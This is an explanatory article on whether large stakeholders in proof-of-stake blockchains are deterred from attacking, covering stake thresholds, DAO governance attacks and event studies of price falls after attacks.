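# Are large stakeholders in proof-of-stake systems motivated to behave well?

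## What is proof of stake, and what can a large stakeholder do with its power?

Proof of stake is a method for keeping a shared ledger consistent across many computers whose owners do not trust one another. Each participant's influence grows with its stake, the amount of the ledger's own currency it has locked up as a deposit. Peercoin, a small cryptocurrency, first used the method in 2012. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, switched to it on 15 September 2022. Many organisations that run on such networks also give members with more tokens more power in votes on rules and on the spending of common funds.

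The ledger is a list of transactions, grouped into blocks. Each block contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old entry must also replace every later block. Digital signatures prove who authorised a payment, but not which payment came first. An owner can sign the same coin over to two people, and both signatures will be genuine. A bank prevents this double-spending by keeping the only authoritative copy of the accounts. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper behind the first cryptocurrency, Nakamoto proposed doing without the bank, which requires all participants to agree on a single order of events.

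An open network can't reliably agree by giving each account one vote, because it has no list of voters and anyone can create thousands of accounts for free. Nakamoto rejected one vote per internet address for this reason. Douceur had already shown in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under "extreme and unrealistic" assumptions. Computer scientists have since called these false identities sybils.

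Open networks therefore base influence on something that costs money. Bitcoin uses computing power, an approach known as proof of work, while proof of stake uses coins. A holder who spreads 1,000 coins over fifty accounts has no more influence than one who keeps them in a single account. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) point out in *Permissionless Consensus* that entry stays open in practice because an outsider can buy coins on an exchange. The drawback is that people can buy power over the ledger.

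Validators propose blocks and vote on them. On Ethereum, anyone who deposits at least 32 ether (the network's currency) can run a validator. Every twelve seconds the software picks one validator at random to propose a block, and others vote on what they have received. Validators earn newly issued ether and a share of transaction fees, and the percentage return is the same for large and small deposits. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026), about 881,000 Ethereum validators held 43.8 million ether at the end of September 2026. This was 35.9% of the supply, and it earned a gross yield of 2.63% a year. On Solana, a rival network, holders had staked 69% of the supply at a yield of 5.99%.

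The number of validators is a poor measure of how many people are in charge, since one firm can run thousands. Many holders also prefer not to run a machine, so they delegate the power attached to their coins to an operator and keep the economic benefit, less a fee. On Ethereum, much of this happens through liquid staking, in which a provider pools deposits of any size and gives each depositor a tradable token in return. Ethereum's own *Frequently Asked Questions* page warns that a few big organisations can come to control much of the stake this way.

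A large stakeholder is a person or firm that controls enough stake, its own or other people's, to change an outcome alone or with a few others. Bitmine Immersion Technologies, a listed American company, comes close. EconoTimes' *Bitmine Immersion Technologies Values Staked Ether (ETH) at $12.3 Billion* (2026) reports that the company had 5,227,037 ether staked on 25 October 2026. That is about 12% of all staked ether, a little over a third of what it would need to stall the network.

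### How much stake is enough

What a large stakeholder can do depends on how the network reaches agreement. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) distinguishes two schools of design, one that imitates Bitcoin's growing chain and one that borrows formal voting from older research on fault-tolerant computing.

In a longest-chain protocol, a lottery weighted by stake decides who adds the next block, and every computer follows the longest branch it has received. An attacker can pay a merchant, secretly build a branch that lacks the payment, and publish it once it is longer than the public one. An attacker with less than half the power needs luck to succeed. Nakamoto calculated the risk for computing power. If the attacker has 10% of it, a merchant who waits for five more blocks runs a risk below one in a thousand. To keep the risk that low, the merchant has to wait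 for 24 blocks if the attacker has 30%, and 340 if the attacker has 45%. An attacker with half the power always catches up, however long the merchant waits. The same race takes place with stake, provided that honest validators build on only one branch. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden also put the limit at one half for the setting in which longest-chain proof of stake operates, and only if messages arrive within a known time.

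A majority holder can also censor transactions. Any validator can leave a transaction out of its own block, but the next proposer will normally include it. A majority holder can refuse to build on any block that contains the transaction, so that the block drops out of the longest branch.

Voting-based protocols add finality, the guarantee that a block stays in the ledger permanently unless holders of a large part of the stake break the rules. Casper, which Buterin and Griffith designed and Ethereum adopted in modified form, uses checkpoints, which occur about every six minutes on Ethereum. Validators sign votes that link an approved checkpoint to a later one. Once validators with two thirds of all deposits have signed the same link, the later checkpoint is also approved, or "justified". It becomes final when another two-thirds vote links it to the checkpoint directly after it. The rules forbid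 a validator from casting two different votes for the same height in the chain, or a vote whose span encloses that of another of its votes.

The one-third threshold follows from the two-thirds vote that a checkpoint needs to become final. If two conflicting checkpoints both become final, their votes add up to at least four thirds of the stake, so at least one third of the stake must have voted on both sides. Buterin and Griffith prove that the owners of that stake must have broken one of the two rules. Their signatures identify them, which makes slashing (automatic confiscation of the deposit) possible.

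Carrying out such an attack takes more than reaching the threshold. The ethereum.org page *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* describes an attacker with 34% of the stake. The attacker votes for both branches, and the honest 66% must split almost evenly between them, so that each branch collects 34 + 33 = 67%. To produce that split, the attacker needs considerable control over which messages reach whom and when. If the attack succeeds, users have to discuss and decide, outside the software, which history to follow.

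A holder of more than a third of the stake can stall the chain simply by switching its validators off. The remaining validators then cannot reach the two thirds needed to make new blocks final. Ethereum counters this with the inactivity leak, a rule that slowly drains the deposits of absent validators until those who remain make up two thirds again. The stall is therefore temporary, and the holder loses part of its deposits.

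Ethereum combines both approaches, so all three thresholds matter. New blocks join the branch with the most voting weight and become final some minutes later. The values below use the price of $2,356 per ether from Bitmine's October report.

| Share of staked ether | Amount | Value | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one third | 14.6 million | $34 billion | Stall finality; with control of message timing, finalise two conflicting histories |
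| More than one half | 21.9 million | $52 billion | Decide which branch grows; censor transactions and reorder recent blocks |
| Two thirds | 29.2 million | $69 billion | Finalise any valid history, including one that replaces blocks already final |

These amounts apply to someone who takes over existing stake. An outsider who buys and deposits unstaked ether also enlarges the total, and so needs 21.9 million ether to reach one third and 43.8 million to reach one half. Reaching two thirds would take 87.6 million, more than the roughly 78 million that is unstaked, so the attacker would have to win over, buy out or break into existing validators.

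A stakeholder with power over consensus can choose which valid transactions enter the ledger and in what order. Even two thirds of the stake does not let anyone spend other people's coins or create new ones outside the rules, because every computer on the network checks each transaction for a valid signature and a sufficient balance, and rejects a block that fails the check, no matter who voted for it. To profit directly, an attacker has to reverse one of its own payments or exploit the order of other people's trades.

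### Votes on rules and money

No such limit protects a common fund when token holders vote on how to spend it. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, token holders control the rules and treasury through votes carried out by code. Its governance tokens trade freely and usually carry one vote each. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, compare these tokens to company shares with voting rights and cite an estimate of more than $30 billion in DAO treasuries. DAOs include Uniswap, an exchange, and Aave and Compound, two lending services.

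Holding ether doesn't give anyone a formal vote on Ethereum's rules. Developers and users settle changes through open discussion, as they do for Bitcoin. In some other proof-of-stake networks, such as Tezos, stakeholders vote on protocol changes in proportion to their stake, so a large stake brings power over both block validation and the rules.

One example of a DAO vote is from July 2024, when a group of buyers resubmitted a proposal to Compound's token holders after it had been defeated twice. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines this case as an attack, alongside the voting rules of 48 large DAOs.

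A proposal often begins with a forum discussion and an informal poll. Neither is binding in most DAOs, and a proposer can skip both. The first binding requirement is the proposal threshold, the minimum voting power a proposer must hold. In most DAOs with a threshold, the proposer must stay at or above it until the end, or the proposal can lapse.

A voting delay may follow. Eleven of the DAOs in the study wait one to seven days, and eight start voting at once or with the next block. The software then takes a snapshot, a record of every balance at a given block, which fixes each voter's weight. Buying or selling tokens after the snapshot doesn't change that weight. In Compound and many other DAOs, tokens count only if their holder has assigned them to a delegate before the snapshot, though holders can name themselves. Delegation here means handing over votes on proposals, while the tokens stay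 in the owner's wallet.

In nearly every DAO, the running tally is public during the voting period. The buyers at Compound exploited this by casting 82% of the votes in favour in the last 34 minutes. They held more than 680,000 tokens, about twice what forum members suspected. Opponents had seen two earlier versions fail and had little time to react. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

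To pass, a proposal normally needs a majority of the votes cast and a quorum, a minimum number of votes without which the result does not count. The exact rules vary, and Aave, for instance, requires a lead of 80,000 votes. Neither condition refers to all the tokens in existence, so the share of all tokens needed to decide a DAO vote falls as turnout falls. On Ethereum, by contrast, a large stakeholder's share of the stake does not depend on whether other holders pay attention. Feichtinger and colleagues note that where votes require delegation, an attacker needs only more tokens than other holders have delegated so far.

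In most DAOs, a successful vote does not move money immediately. The proposal first enters a timelock, a compulsory delay that gives users who object time to withdraw their assets. Pahari and colleagues found delays of one to three days, and none in nine of the 24 DAOs that vote directly on the blockchain. After the delay, anyone can trigger the proposal's code, and if it transfers the treasury to a stranger, the DAO loses the money. In the other 24 DAOs, the vote takes place on a separate website, and a small group of trusted signatories carries out the result but can refuse to do so.

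### What counts as misbehaviour

A large stakeholder behaves well, for present purposes, if it follows the protocol and does not use its votes to take other people's assets. This is a modest standard. A holder who votes for lower fees because it pays a lot of fees is pursuing its own interest, as shareholders do, and meets it. So does an operator whose machines fail by accident, even though the network may suffer the same delay as in an attack. A stakeholder can fail the standard in several ways:

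- Double-spending: it pays someone, receives the goods or another currency, and then replaces the part of the ledger that contains the payment.
- Censorship: it keeps certain people's valid transactions out of the ledger.
- Halting the chain: it withholds votes so that nothing becomes final. This earns nothing in itself, although a bet on a falling price can make it pay.
- Looting a treasury: it passes a proposal that sends common funds to itself. One attacker did this to Synthetify, a DAO whose tokens were there to buy.
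- Small manipulations: it reorders trades for profit, or shifts a rule slightly in its own favour at other users' expense, for example by loosening the collateral requirement on its own loans.

Attacks on consensus and attacks on governance have little in common technically. To double-spend, a validator must either contradict its own signed votes or outweigh everyone else's, and the network's software can detect at least the contradiction. A stakeholder who loots a treasury through a governance vote breaks no rule that the software could check, because it has enough tokens to win the vote and the code then carries out the proposal as written.

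The defence is nevertheless the same in both cases. In *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, it is that a majority attacker puts enormous value at risk, because other users can abandon the attacker's chain and leave the attacker with coins that nobody wants. Pahari and colleagues give a similar reason for making proposers keep their tokens until execution, which is that the proposers are then affected by the outcome. Both arguments assume that anyone with enough stake to do serious damage also owns a great deal of the asset that would lose value.

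## Why should a large holder lose by attacking?

The argument predates proof of stake and appears in the Bitcoin paper. Nakamoto imagined a greedy attacker with more computing power than all honest participants together, who could either take back his own payments or follow the rules and earn new coins. Nakamoto expected following the rules to be more profitable, because it would bring the attacker more new coins than everyone else combined, while fraud would undermine "the system and the validity of his own wealth".

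Nakamoto did not calculate any of this. The remark about wealth also fits miners imperfectly, because a miner needs machines rather than coins and can sell coins as soon as it earns them. It seems to fit proof of stake much better, because voting power there consists of coins. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Proof of Stake*, a forum member called QuantumMechanic was probably the first to propose the method. The wiki lists as an advantage that an attacker would have to own nearly half of all coins and would therefore suffer from its own attack.

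Peercoin's designers, King and Nadal (2012), relied on cost instead. In *PPCoin*, they based power on coin age, the number of coins multiplied by how long their owner has held them. Ten coins held for 90 days give 900 coin-days, and producing a block uses them up. King and Nadal argued that a large stake might cost more to acquire than a large share of mining power, and that an attacker would use up coin age during the attack. They conceded that saved-up coin age might make double-spending cheaper, so they had a central party broadcast checkpoints a few times a day, which froze the ledger's history.

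Ethereum's founder, Buterin (2014), also started with the cost of an attack. In *On Stake*, he estimated that attacking a proof-of-work network costs about as much as the network pays its miners in two hours, whereas attacking proof of stake requires 51% of all the coins. Later in the essay, he weakened the comparison by noting that an attacker needs the use of the coins for only a few hours and doesn't have to own them. In a perfectly efficient market, that might cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

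Early proof-of-stake designs had a further problem, known as "nothing at stake". If the chain split, a validator could build on both branches without penalty and collect the reward on whichever one won. An attacker then had to outweigh only the validators who refused on principle to do this. *Proof of Stake FAQs*, a guide written before Ethereum's switch, considers the reply that validators would stay on one branch to "preserve the value of their investment", but points out that a small holder's vote rarely decides whether an attack succeeds, so the holder risks little by joining in. This reasoning doesn't apply to a large stakeholder, whose vote often does decide the outcome.

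Joint-stock companies work on a similar principle. They give votes in proportion to shares, on the reasoning that whoever has invested most gains most from good decisions and loses most from bad ones. But a large shareholder can still profit at the company's expense. One who owns 10% of a company and manages to take $100 from it keeps the $100 and bears only $10 of the loss. Company law therefore imposes duties on directors and lets other shareholders sue, rather than relying on self-interest. An anonymous validator or token holder faces no such lawsuit unless someone can identify it.

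### The condition for deterrence

The argument can be stated as an inequality. Suppose a holder's stake is worth S before the attack. The attack lowers the price by a fraction d, relative to where it would otherwise have been, and the price does not recover. The protocol slashes stake worth L. The remaining stake, S − L, loses d(S − L) in value. The holder may also have a hedge of size H, such as a bet against the token, which gains dH as the price falls. If B is the private gain, the amount the attacker alone receives, the attack does not pay when

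B < L + d(S − L) − dH.

The right-hand side equals L + d(S − L − H). The amount in brackets is the attacker's net exposure to the price after slashing and hedging.

Suppose a network's tokens are worth $10 billion in total and one holder has 10% of them, so S is $1 billion. If an attack lowers the price by 30%, and the holder isn't slashed and has no hedge, it loses $300 million, so stealing less than that is unprofitable. A holder this large can do real damage. If 30% of all tokens are staked, including the holder's, it controls a third of the stake. In a DAO, it wins a simple majority vote if there is a quorum and holders of less than 10% of the tokens vote against it.

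The threshold is sensitive to d. If the price falls by only 5%, any theft above $50 million is profitable, and if the price recovers completely, any theft is. In the original example, slashing half the stake raises the threshold to $650 million, and a hedge of $1 billion without slashing lowers it to zero.

The 10% holder's $300 million loss is also much less than the total damage. A 30% fall in price costs all holders $3 billion, of which the others bear $2.7 billion. The 10% holder would therefore profit from an attack that brought it $301 million. Deterrence grows with the attacker's share of all tokens, but the attacker bears the whole loss only if it owns every token.

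What the attacker steals also matters, because B has to be measured after the attack. If the attacker steals $400 million of the network's own token and its price falls by 30%, the tokens are worth $280 million, so the attack is unprofitable. The same amount stolen in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers aim to keep them at one dollar, would still be worth $400 million.

### What has to be true

The inequality protects a network only under these conditions:

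- The price falls because of the attack, and stays down.
- The attacker still holds its stake when the price falls.
- The voter owns the coins it votes with.
- The private gain has a limit.
- The attacker wants money, and has no other reason to attack.
- Nobody who values the attack more highly can simply buy the stake.

Designers have the most control over when the attacker can sell. A protocol can lock deposits and delay withdrawals, so others have time to notice an attack before the attacker gets its coins out. Many DAOs don't lock tokens, so a voter can sell them after the snapshot and before the proposal takes effect.

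Slashing adds a loss that does not depend on the market, but a protocol can apply it only to offences that leave proof, such as contradictory signatures. Censorship leaves no such proof. *Proof of Stake FAQs* notes that software can't distinguish a suppressed transaction from one with too low a fee or one that nobody sent.

Some systems and users can limit the private gain from an attack. A DAO can cap how much a single proposal may spend, and a merchant can wait longer before delivering goods for a large payment. But the designers of an open blockchain have no similar control over the value of everything other people trade on it.

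Software can verify which key signed a vote, but not who owns the coins behind it or whether the owner has bet against the price elsewhere. A staking company that votes with $1 billion of coins may own only $50 million of them. In that case S is $50 million, and a 30% fall in the coin's price costs the company $15 million plus whatever business it loses.

Designers cannot guarantee that the price will fall after an attack, because that depends on how buyers and sellers react, yet security models assume it will. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), which analyses networks that pay miners for useful computation, assumes that a successful double-spending attack makes the token crash and the attacker's block rewards worthless.

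A designer also cannot choose the attacker's motive. *Privacy is Fungibility* (2026) points out that a competitor might attack for a benefit outside the network. Such an attacker may want a large fall in price, in which case a design that relies on a large d makes the attack more attractive.

*It Will Cost You Nothing to 'Kill' a Proof-of-Stake Crypto-Currency* (Houy, 2014) argues that an attacker who buys the stake will succeed at no cost if the attacker's motive is strong enough and everyone knows about it. Suppose a rich enemy of the network announces that it will buy 51% of the coins and use them to wreck the network. Holders who believe the announcement expect their coins to become worthless, so each of them is better off selling at any price than keeping them. The enemy then buys its majority for almost nothing, so it has almost nothing to lose when the price falls further.

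Buterin accepted that this makes proof of stake less advantageous but didn't think it was fatal, because anyone who could make such a threat credible could probably overwhelm a proof-of-work network too. A later post on the same blog, Ethereum Foundation's *p epsilon attack* (2015), adds that the argument could in principle extend to specialised mining machines. Much depends on whether holders believe the threat. If most of them doubt it and keep their coins, the price stays up and the enemy has to pay for half the supply. A protocol can help holders by limiting how quickly new stake gains voting power, but it can't stop people from selling a token that trades freely.

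### What it costs to make attacks unprofitable

So far the size of the stake has been a given. In *Trust at Scale*, the economist Eric Budish (2025) asks how much stake or computing power a network will attract and what users have to pay for it. He combines two conditions that apply to any open network, whether participants commit machines or coins.

The zero-profit condition describes honest participation. Let N be the amount of computing power or stake, c the cost of supplying one unit of it for the time it takes to produce a block, and p the reward for the block. For a staker, c is the return it gives up by locking its coins away. If p is greater than Nc, taking part is profitable and more people join. If p is smaller, some leave. The numbers settle where

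Nc = p.

The incentive-compatibility condition requires an attack to cost more than it brings in. An outside attacker needs more power than all honest participants, say A times as much, and has to keep it up for the time of t blocks. Let V be the value of a successful attack. The network is safe from this attacker if

A × N × c × t > V.

Since Nc equals p, the two conditions together give

p > V / (A × t).

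The reward for each block must therefore exceed a fixed fraction of the largest possible theft. If theft becomes a thousand times more lucrative, the network has to pay a thousand times as much for every block, whether or not anyone attacks. Courts and police are cheaper because they don't have to be present at every transaction. The threat of punishment deters fraud in many places at once, and the state pays for a trial only when someone cheats.

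An earlier version of the paper, Budish (2024), gives figures for this in Bitcoin. The attacker double-spends an hour's worth of payments, and the recipients wait another hour before handing over what it has bought. The cheapest way to do this takes 1.43 times the honest miners' computing power for an average of 14 blocks. That costs as much as honest miners spend on 20 blocks, so each block must pay at least 5% of V. Bitcoin produces about 144 blocks a day, so over a year the network must pay more than 2,600 times the amount being protected. Protecting against a $1 billion theft would cost $2.6 trillion a year, and protecting against a $40 billion theft would cost as much as the whole world produced in 2023.

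These figures include only a few hours of the attacker's running costs. An attack costs more if it also destroys the value of the attacker's equipment or coins. Bitcoin miners now use chips that can do nothing but mine, so a collapse in the price of bitcoin would make their machines worthless. Budish estimates that if attackers lose their capital this way, securing Bitcoin becomes about 2,500 times cheaper.

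The difference is just as large for stake. Suppose that holders have staked $3 billion of the $10 billion in the running example and earn 3% a year, close to the return on Ethereum. An outsider who borrows another $3 billion of coins for a day at that rate pays about $250,000. An outsider who owns the coins loses $900 million if their price falls by 30% and doesn't recover. Without slashing, the fall in price provides nearly all of the network's protection.

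Even then, the cost rises in proportion to the amount at risk, though from a much lower level. When the price falls by 30%, a holder with a third of the stake loses a tenth of the total stake's value. To make a $1 billion theft unprofitable for that holder, the network needs $10 billion of stake, which costs $300 million a year in rewards at 3%. Deterring a $2 billion theft takes twice as much stake and rewards.

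Heavier use of a network may raise the price of its token and so provide the extra protection, but the price need not rise with use. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) makes this point about Ethereum. As people move more stablecoins across the network, an attacker can double-spend larger sums in dollars, but the penalty is still a quantity of ether, and its dollar value need not rise as much.

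Budish considers three ways an attacker could lose its capital and finds a problem with each. A price collapse also hurts honest holders and gives saboteurs a reason to attack. Confiscation by the protocol spares honest holders, but an attacker with two thirds of the stake can escape it. Legal punishment would work, but the network would then depend on the courts that Nakamoto's design was supposed to make unnecessary.

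### Attacks that cost nothing

The incentive-compatibility condition above includes what the attacker spends but not what they earn. An attacker who replaces the public chain with their own also collects the rewards for the blocks in it. Budish proves that in the best case for the attacker, these rewards cancel out the spending, because the attacker pays Nc for each block's worth of work and receives an equal amount, p, for each block. The proof requires that the attacker's costs are no higher than anyone else's, that the protocol does not make blocks harder to produce during the attack, and that the price does not fall. Budish considers the absence of extra costs unrealistic but useful as a benchmark.

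The result undermines the first half of Nakamoto's argument, because a steady income of new coins is no reason to be honest if an attacker earns the same income. The argument then depends only on the attacker's concern for the value of its wealth.

Gans and Halaburda (2023), in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, show that the cost of an attack can even be negative for an existing participant. Their analysis covers proof-of-stake networks that follow the longest chain. For example, if a validator holds 60% of the stake on such a network, the lottery picks it for about 60 of every 100 time slots and other validators for about 40. Normally the chain grows by 100 blocks in that time. To attack, the validator builds a private branch from only its own 60 blocks, while the public branch grows by only 40. When the validator releases its longer branch, the network drops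 the 40 public blocks along with their rewards.

The validator has produced 60 blocks, as many as it would have produced honestly, and its coins would have been in the protocol either way. But its fee income has risen, because users have submitted enough transactions for 100 blocks and only 60 are available, so the validator can pick the transactions with the highest fees. It earns more than it would by following the rules, even if it reverses none of its own payments. Gans and Halaburda conclude that once a single validator holds a majority, there is no equilibrium without an attack.

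The extra income depends on congestion. If blocks have spare room, fees do not rise and the attack costs exactly nothing. Gans and Halaburda also exclude the voting-based protocols that most proof-of-stake networks now use. Their result therefore does not apply directly to Ethereum, where a majority holder can't replace finalized blocks just by building a longer branch.

Gans and Halaburda's most important assumption is that the attack leaves the price unchanged, so d is zero in the deterrence inequality. With no slashing either, the right-hand side is zero and any gain is enough to motivate an attack. Even a small fall in price would change this. If the total stake is again worth $3 billion, the validator in this example owns $1.8 billion of it, and a lasting fall of 1% would cost it $18 million, which it would have to recover from the additional fees. But an attack can lower the price only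 if people notice it, and Gans and Halaburda warn that a validator could carry out this kind of attack in short bursts that even honest participants might miss. They conclude that the security of these networks comes from outside the protocol, and they describe the evidence that falling prices deter attackers as mixed.

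## Does an attack bring the price down?

In the deterrence inequality, d is the fraction by which an attack lowers the coin's price. Economists estimate d with event studies. They work out how the price normally moves with the rest of the market, then subtract that expected movement from the actual movement in the hours or days around an event. The difference, called the abnormal return, is their estimate of the event's effect.

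In *Cryptocurrency Value and 51% Attacks* (2019), Shanaev, Shuraeva and colleagues applied this method to 14 majority attacks on 13 proof-of-work coins. Prices fell by 12% to 15% immediately and were still below their earlier level a week later. One of the coins was Bitcoin Gold. In May 2018 an attacker sent about $18 million worth of it to exchanges and then rewrote the ledger to take the coins back.

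Even the prospect of an attack can lower the price. Bitcoin's price fell in 2014 when GHash.io, a group of miners who pooled their computing power, came close to having a majority of the network's total, according to *Social Media Perceptions of 51% Attacks on Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2023). Several miners then left the pool to reduce its share.

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, nevertheless judge that the evidence for a price crash after double-spending "has been weak". A fall of 12% to 15% is much smaller than a crash. Nakamoto's argument also requires the fall to last, and a week is too short to show that it does.

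They give this weak evidence as one reason the case for Bitcoin's security has changed. The newer argument is that users could respond to an attack by changing the mathematical function that mining machines compute, which would make the attacker's machines worthless, along with those of honest miners.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Majority attacks mostly hit small coins, and in a small market a few large sales can move the price. A double-spender typically sells coins on an exchange before taking them back, so part of the measured fall may come from the attacker's own selling. On a large network the same sale would hardly affect the price, but an attack would attract far more attention, so the results for small coins are a poor guide to how an attack would affect ether's price.

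The sample also contains only attacks that took place. It leaves out any that people decided against because they expected the price to collapse, so the average fall from all possible attacks could be larger than 15%. Attackers on proof-of-work networks can often rent computing power without owning any of the coin, so their willingness to attack is weak evidence of how a large owner would behave.

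Prices often start moving before the public learns of an attack. The Block's *University researchers*, a summary of the 2019 study, reports that coins made unusual gains in the two days before an attack. Shanaev and colleagues suspect insider trading or pump-and-dump schemes, in which someone drives up a price to sell at the top. If a scheme has raised the price by 10% when the attack begins, a return to the normal level looks like a 9% fall caused by the attack. If news instead leaks early and insiders sell, some of the fall comes before the study's starting point, and the estimate of the fall is too low.

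*Pricing the Unprovable* (2026) ran into this problem with Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the details of payments. Its developers had found a serious flaw in the software. In the 24 hours after the first notice, the price rose about 18% more than Bitcoin's movements would predict, and it barely moved when the developers announced and confirmed a repair. It fell by about 16% after the news that nobody could rule out past exploitation of the flaw, but it had already been falling before then, so the study cannot attribute the drop to that news.

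The price also reacts less to a theft because victims sometimes get their money back. In 2016 an attacker stole from The DAO, an early investment fund run by token vote on Ethereum. Most of Ethereum's users moved to a new version of the ledger on 20 July 2016, which returned the funds (Fortune, 2026). Traders who expect such a rescue have less reason to sell, so the price after a theft partly reflects the chance that someone will undo it.

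A longer observation period would not solve the problem. If a token's price typically moves by 5% a day and those moves are independent, it will typically move by about 95% over a year (5% times the square root of 365). Fourteen cases are far too few to detect a lasting 10% loss among movements of that size.

### Thefts from DAOs

More data exist on governance tokens, though mostly from ordinary thefts. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (Kitzler, Paquet-Clouston and Haslhofer, 2025) studied 22 incidents between 2020 and 2022 that affected 14 tokens. It compared each token with up to six others whose prices had moved in parallel with it over the preceding months, and measured the gap every six hours from one day before the announcement to two days after.

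In 12 of the 22 incidents, the token's price fell by a statistically significant amount, ranging from 1.5% to 59.3% and averaging 13.5%. In four of the other ten, the price rose significantly. The token of SushiSwap, an exchange, gained 36% after a theft of $15,000. BadgerDAO lost $120 million, and its token's price barely changed. Across all 22 incidents, the average change was a fall of about 5%.

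The earlier research that Kitzler and colleagues review is just as inconsistent. One study of thefts between 2014 and 2019 found that prices often rose afterwards, perhaps because the news drew attention to the coin. Another found that Bitcoin's price fell 1.5% on the day of an attack on an exchange, and that the effect weakened after 2019.

None of the 22 incidents was an attack through a vote. Half exploited faults in a DAO's code, and most of the rest involved fake websites, phishing or flash loans (loans taken and repaid within a single transaction). Token buyers may see a fault in the code as a one-off mistake that developers can fix. If someone buys enough votes to empty a treasury, the weakness is in the voting system itself, so the price might fall further. But it might fall less if the treasury was only a small part of the token's value.

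### The break-even point for BONK

In July 2026, an attacker won a vote in BonkDAO on a proposal that contained a hidden transfer of about $20 million worth of BONK, a token on Solana, from the DAO's treasury. The price of BONK fell by about 7%. The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* reports a fall of just over 9%, based on the site's own price page.

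For a theft of $20 million to be unprofitable at d = 7%, the attacker's holding S must satisfy

0.07 × S > $20 million,

so S must be more than about $286 million. The security company Halborn estimates that the attacker paid $4.4 million for about 1% of the supply, which puts the value of all BONK at roughly $440 million. Only someone who owned about 65% of all BONK would have lost more on its tokens than it stole. With a fall of 9%, the break-even holding is $222 million, or about half of the supply.

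A 7% fall would have cost the attacker only about $300,000 on their own tokens, and the attacker did not hold them for long. The wallet that had cast the votes began selling about an hour after the theft and sold $5.3 million worth of BONK, according to *BonkDAO*, an article on Rekt, a site that documents cryptocurrency thefts. BonkDAO made its first statement hours later.

The fall in price probably cost the attacker more on the stolen tokens than on the purchased ones, since 7% of $20 million is $1.4 million. Even the 7% may overstate the loss of confidence. The Block reports that the thief moved stolen BONK towards exchanges, which put downward pressure on the price. If the treasury had held stablecoins, the thief would have had no stolen BONK to sell.

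In the running example, a holder owns 10% of a network's tokens, worth $1 billion, and faces neither slashing nor a hedge. The largest theft that its losses would deter depends on which estimate of d is right:

| Fall in price | Source of the figure | Loss to the 10% holder |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Assumption in the running example | $300 million |
| 12% to 15% | Majority attacks in Shanaev and colleagues | $120 million to $150 million |
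| 7% | BONK, July 2026 | $70 million |
| 5% | Average of all 22 incidents in Kitzler and colleagues | $50 million |

If the price fell 7%, a holder would need $4.3 billion of tokens, 43% of the total, to face the $300 million loss in the original example. None of these percentages comes from a majority attack on a large proof-of-stake network, so they are only illustrative. Even a small percentage fall can mean a large loss for a big holder. In October 2026, a third of all staked ether was worth $34 billion, so someone who owned that much would lose about $2.4 billion from a 7% fall.

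### When the price falls first

A fall in price can also come before an attack and make it easier. If a token loses most of its value for some other reason, a controlling stake becomes cheap.

This happened to Terra, a proof-of-stake network, in May 2022. Holders of its stablecoin, UST, could exchange each unit for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, the token that validators staked. When UST slipped below a dollar, holders rushed to make the exchange. The new LUNA lowered the token's price, so each further unit of UST exchanged created even more LUNA. yyctrader reports in *Terra Temporarily Halts Blockchain To Prevent Governance Attack* that the supply grew from about 350 million LUNA on 9 May to nearly 34 billion a few days later, and the price fell by 98% to two cents.

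All the tokens validators had staked before the collapse came from those first 350 million. At two cents each, another 350 million cost $7 million. Anyone who bought and staked that many would have had at least as much voting power as all existing validators combined, provided nobody else staked new tokens. Large purchases would have raised the price somewhat, but sellers were creating billions of tokens.

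Terra's validators stopped the chain on 12 May to prevent a takeover because, according to Forkast, an attack had become cheaper. They restarted it about two hours later with new delegations disabled, so that newly bought LUNA could not add to anyone's voting power. Fortune (2022) reported that they halted it again about eight hours and 4,089 blocks later to work out how to rebuild the network. Terra was safe from a buyer of cheap tokens during those hours because its validators had suspended the rule that gave voting power to anyone who staked and, for part of the time, the network itself.

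A collapse is dangerous because it shrinks d as well as the price. If holders already expect a token to become worthless, an attack can't lower its price much further. Someone who bought LUNA at two cents would have had a small S and a d close to zero, and so almost nothing to lose by attacking.

Measuring security by the value of the stake is therefore circular. An attack is expensive because the coin is valuable, and the coin is valuable partly because people believe the network is safe. The measure is highest when few people are worried about an attack. If people lose confidence in the network, the coin loses value and an attack becomes cheaper.

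*Babylon* (Tas, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a vicious cycle in new networks, where a low token value makes the network cheap to attack, which keeps away the valuable applications that would have raised the token's value. The paper proposes that, until the token is worth more, a new network should treat a block as final only once Bitcoin miners' computing power also protects a record of it.

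On an established network, a fall in price can reduce security in two ways. Each coin becomes cheaper for an attacker to buy, and if validators leave, the attacker needs fewer coins to outweigh those who remain. *What if Ether goes to zero?* (Biancotti, 2026), a Bank of Italy paper, considers a large and lasting fall in the price of ether. Validators are paid in ether, so some might leave, which could slow or stop transactions and leave the network more exposed to attack. Ethereum partly offsets this by raising the percentage return for validators who stay, but they receive it in the same falling currency.

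Biancotti uses the term "security budget" for the cost of acquiring half of all staked ether. In September 2025 it was about 17 million ether, or $71 billion, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s hidden ‘death spiral’ mechanic could freeze $800 billion in assets*. By October 2026, half of the staked ether had risen to 21.9 million, but the price had fallen by more than 40%, so the cost of an attack had fallen by more than a quarter, to about $52 billion.

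The value at risk does not necessarily fall with the token's price, and on a declining network it can far exceed the cost of the tokens needed for an attack. In September 2026, an attacker needed only $20,200 of tokens to take control of applications holding $9.5 million on Neutron, a chain that had stopped active development in June, as White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*.

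Slashing penalties also shrink with the price. If the 10% holder in the running example loses its whole stake, the penalty is $1 billion at the original price but $200 million after an 80% fall.

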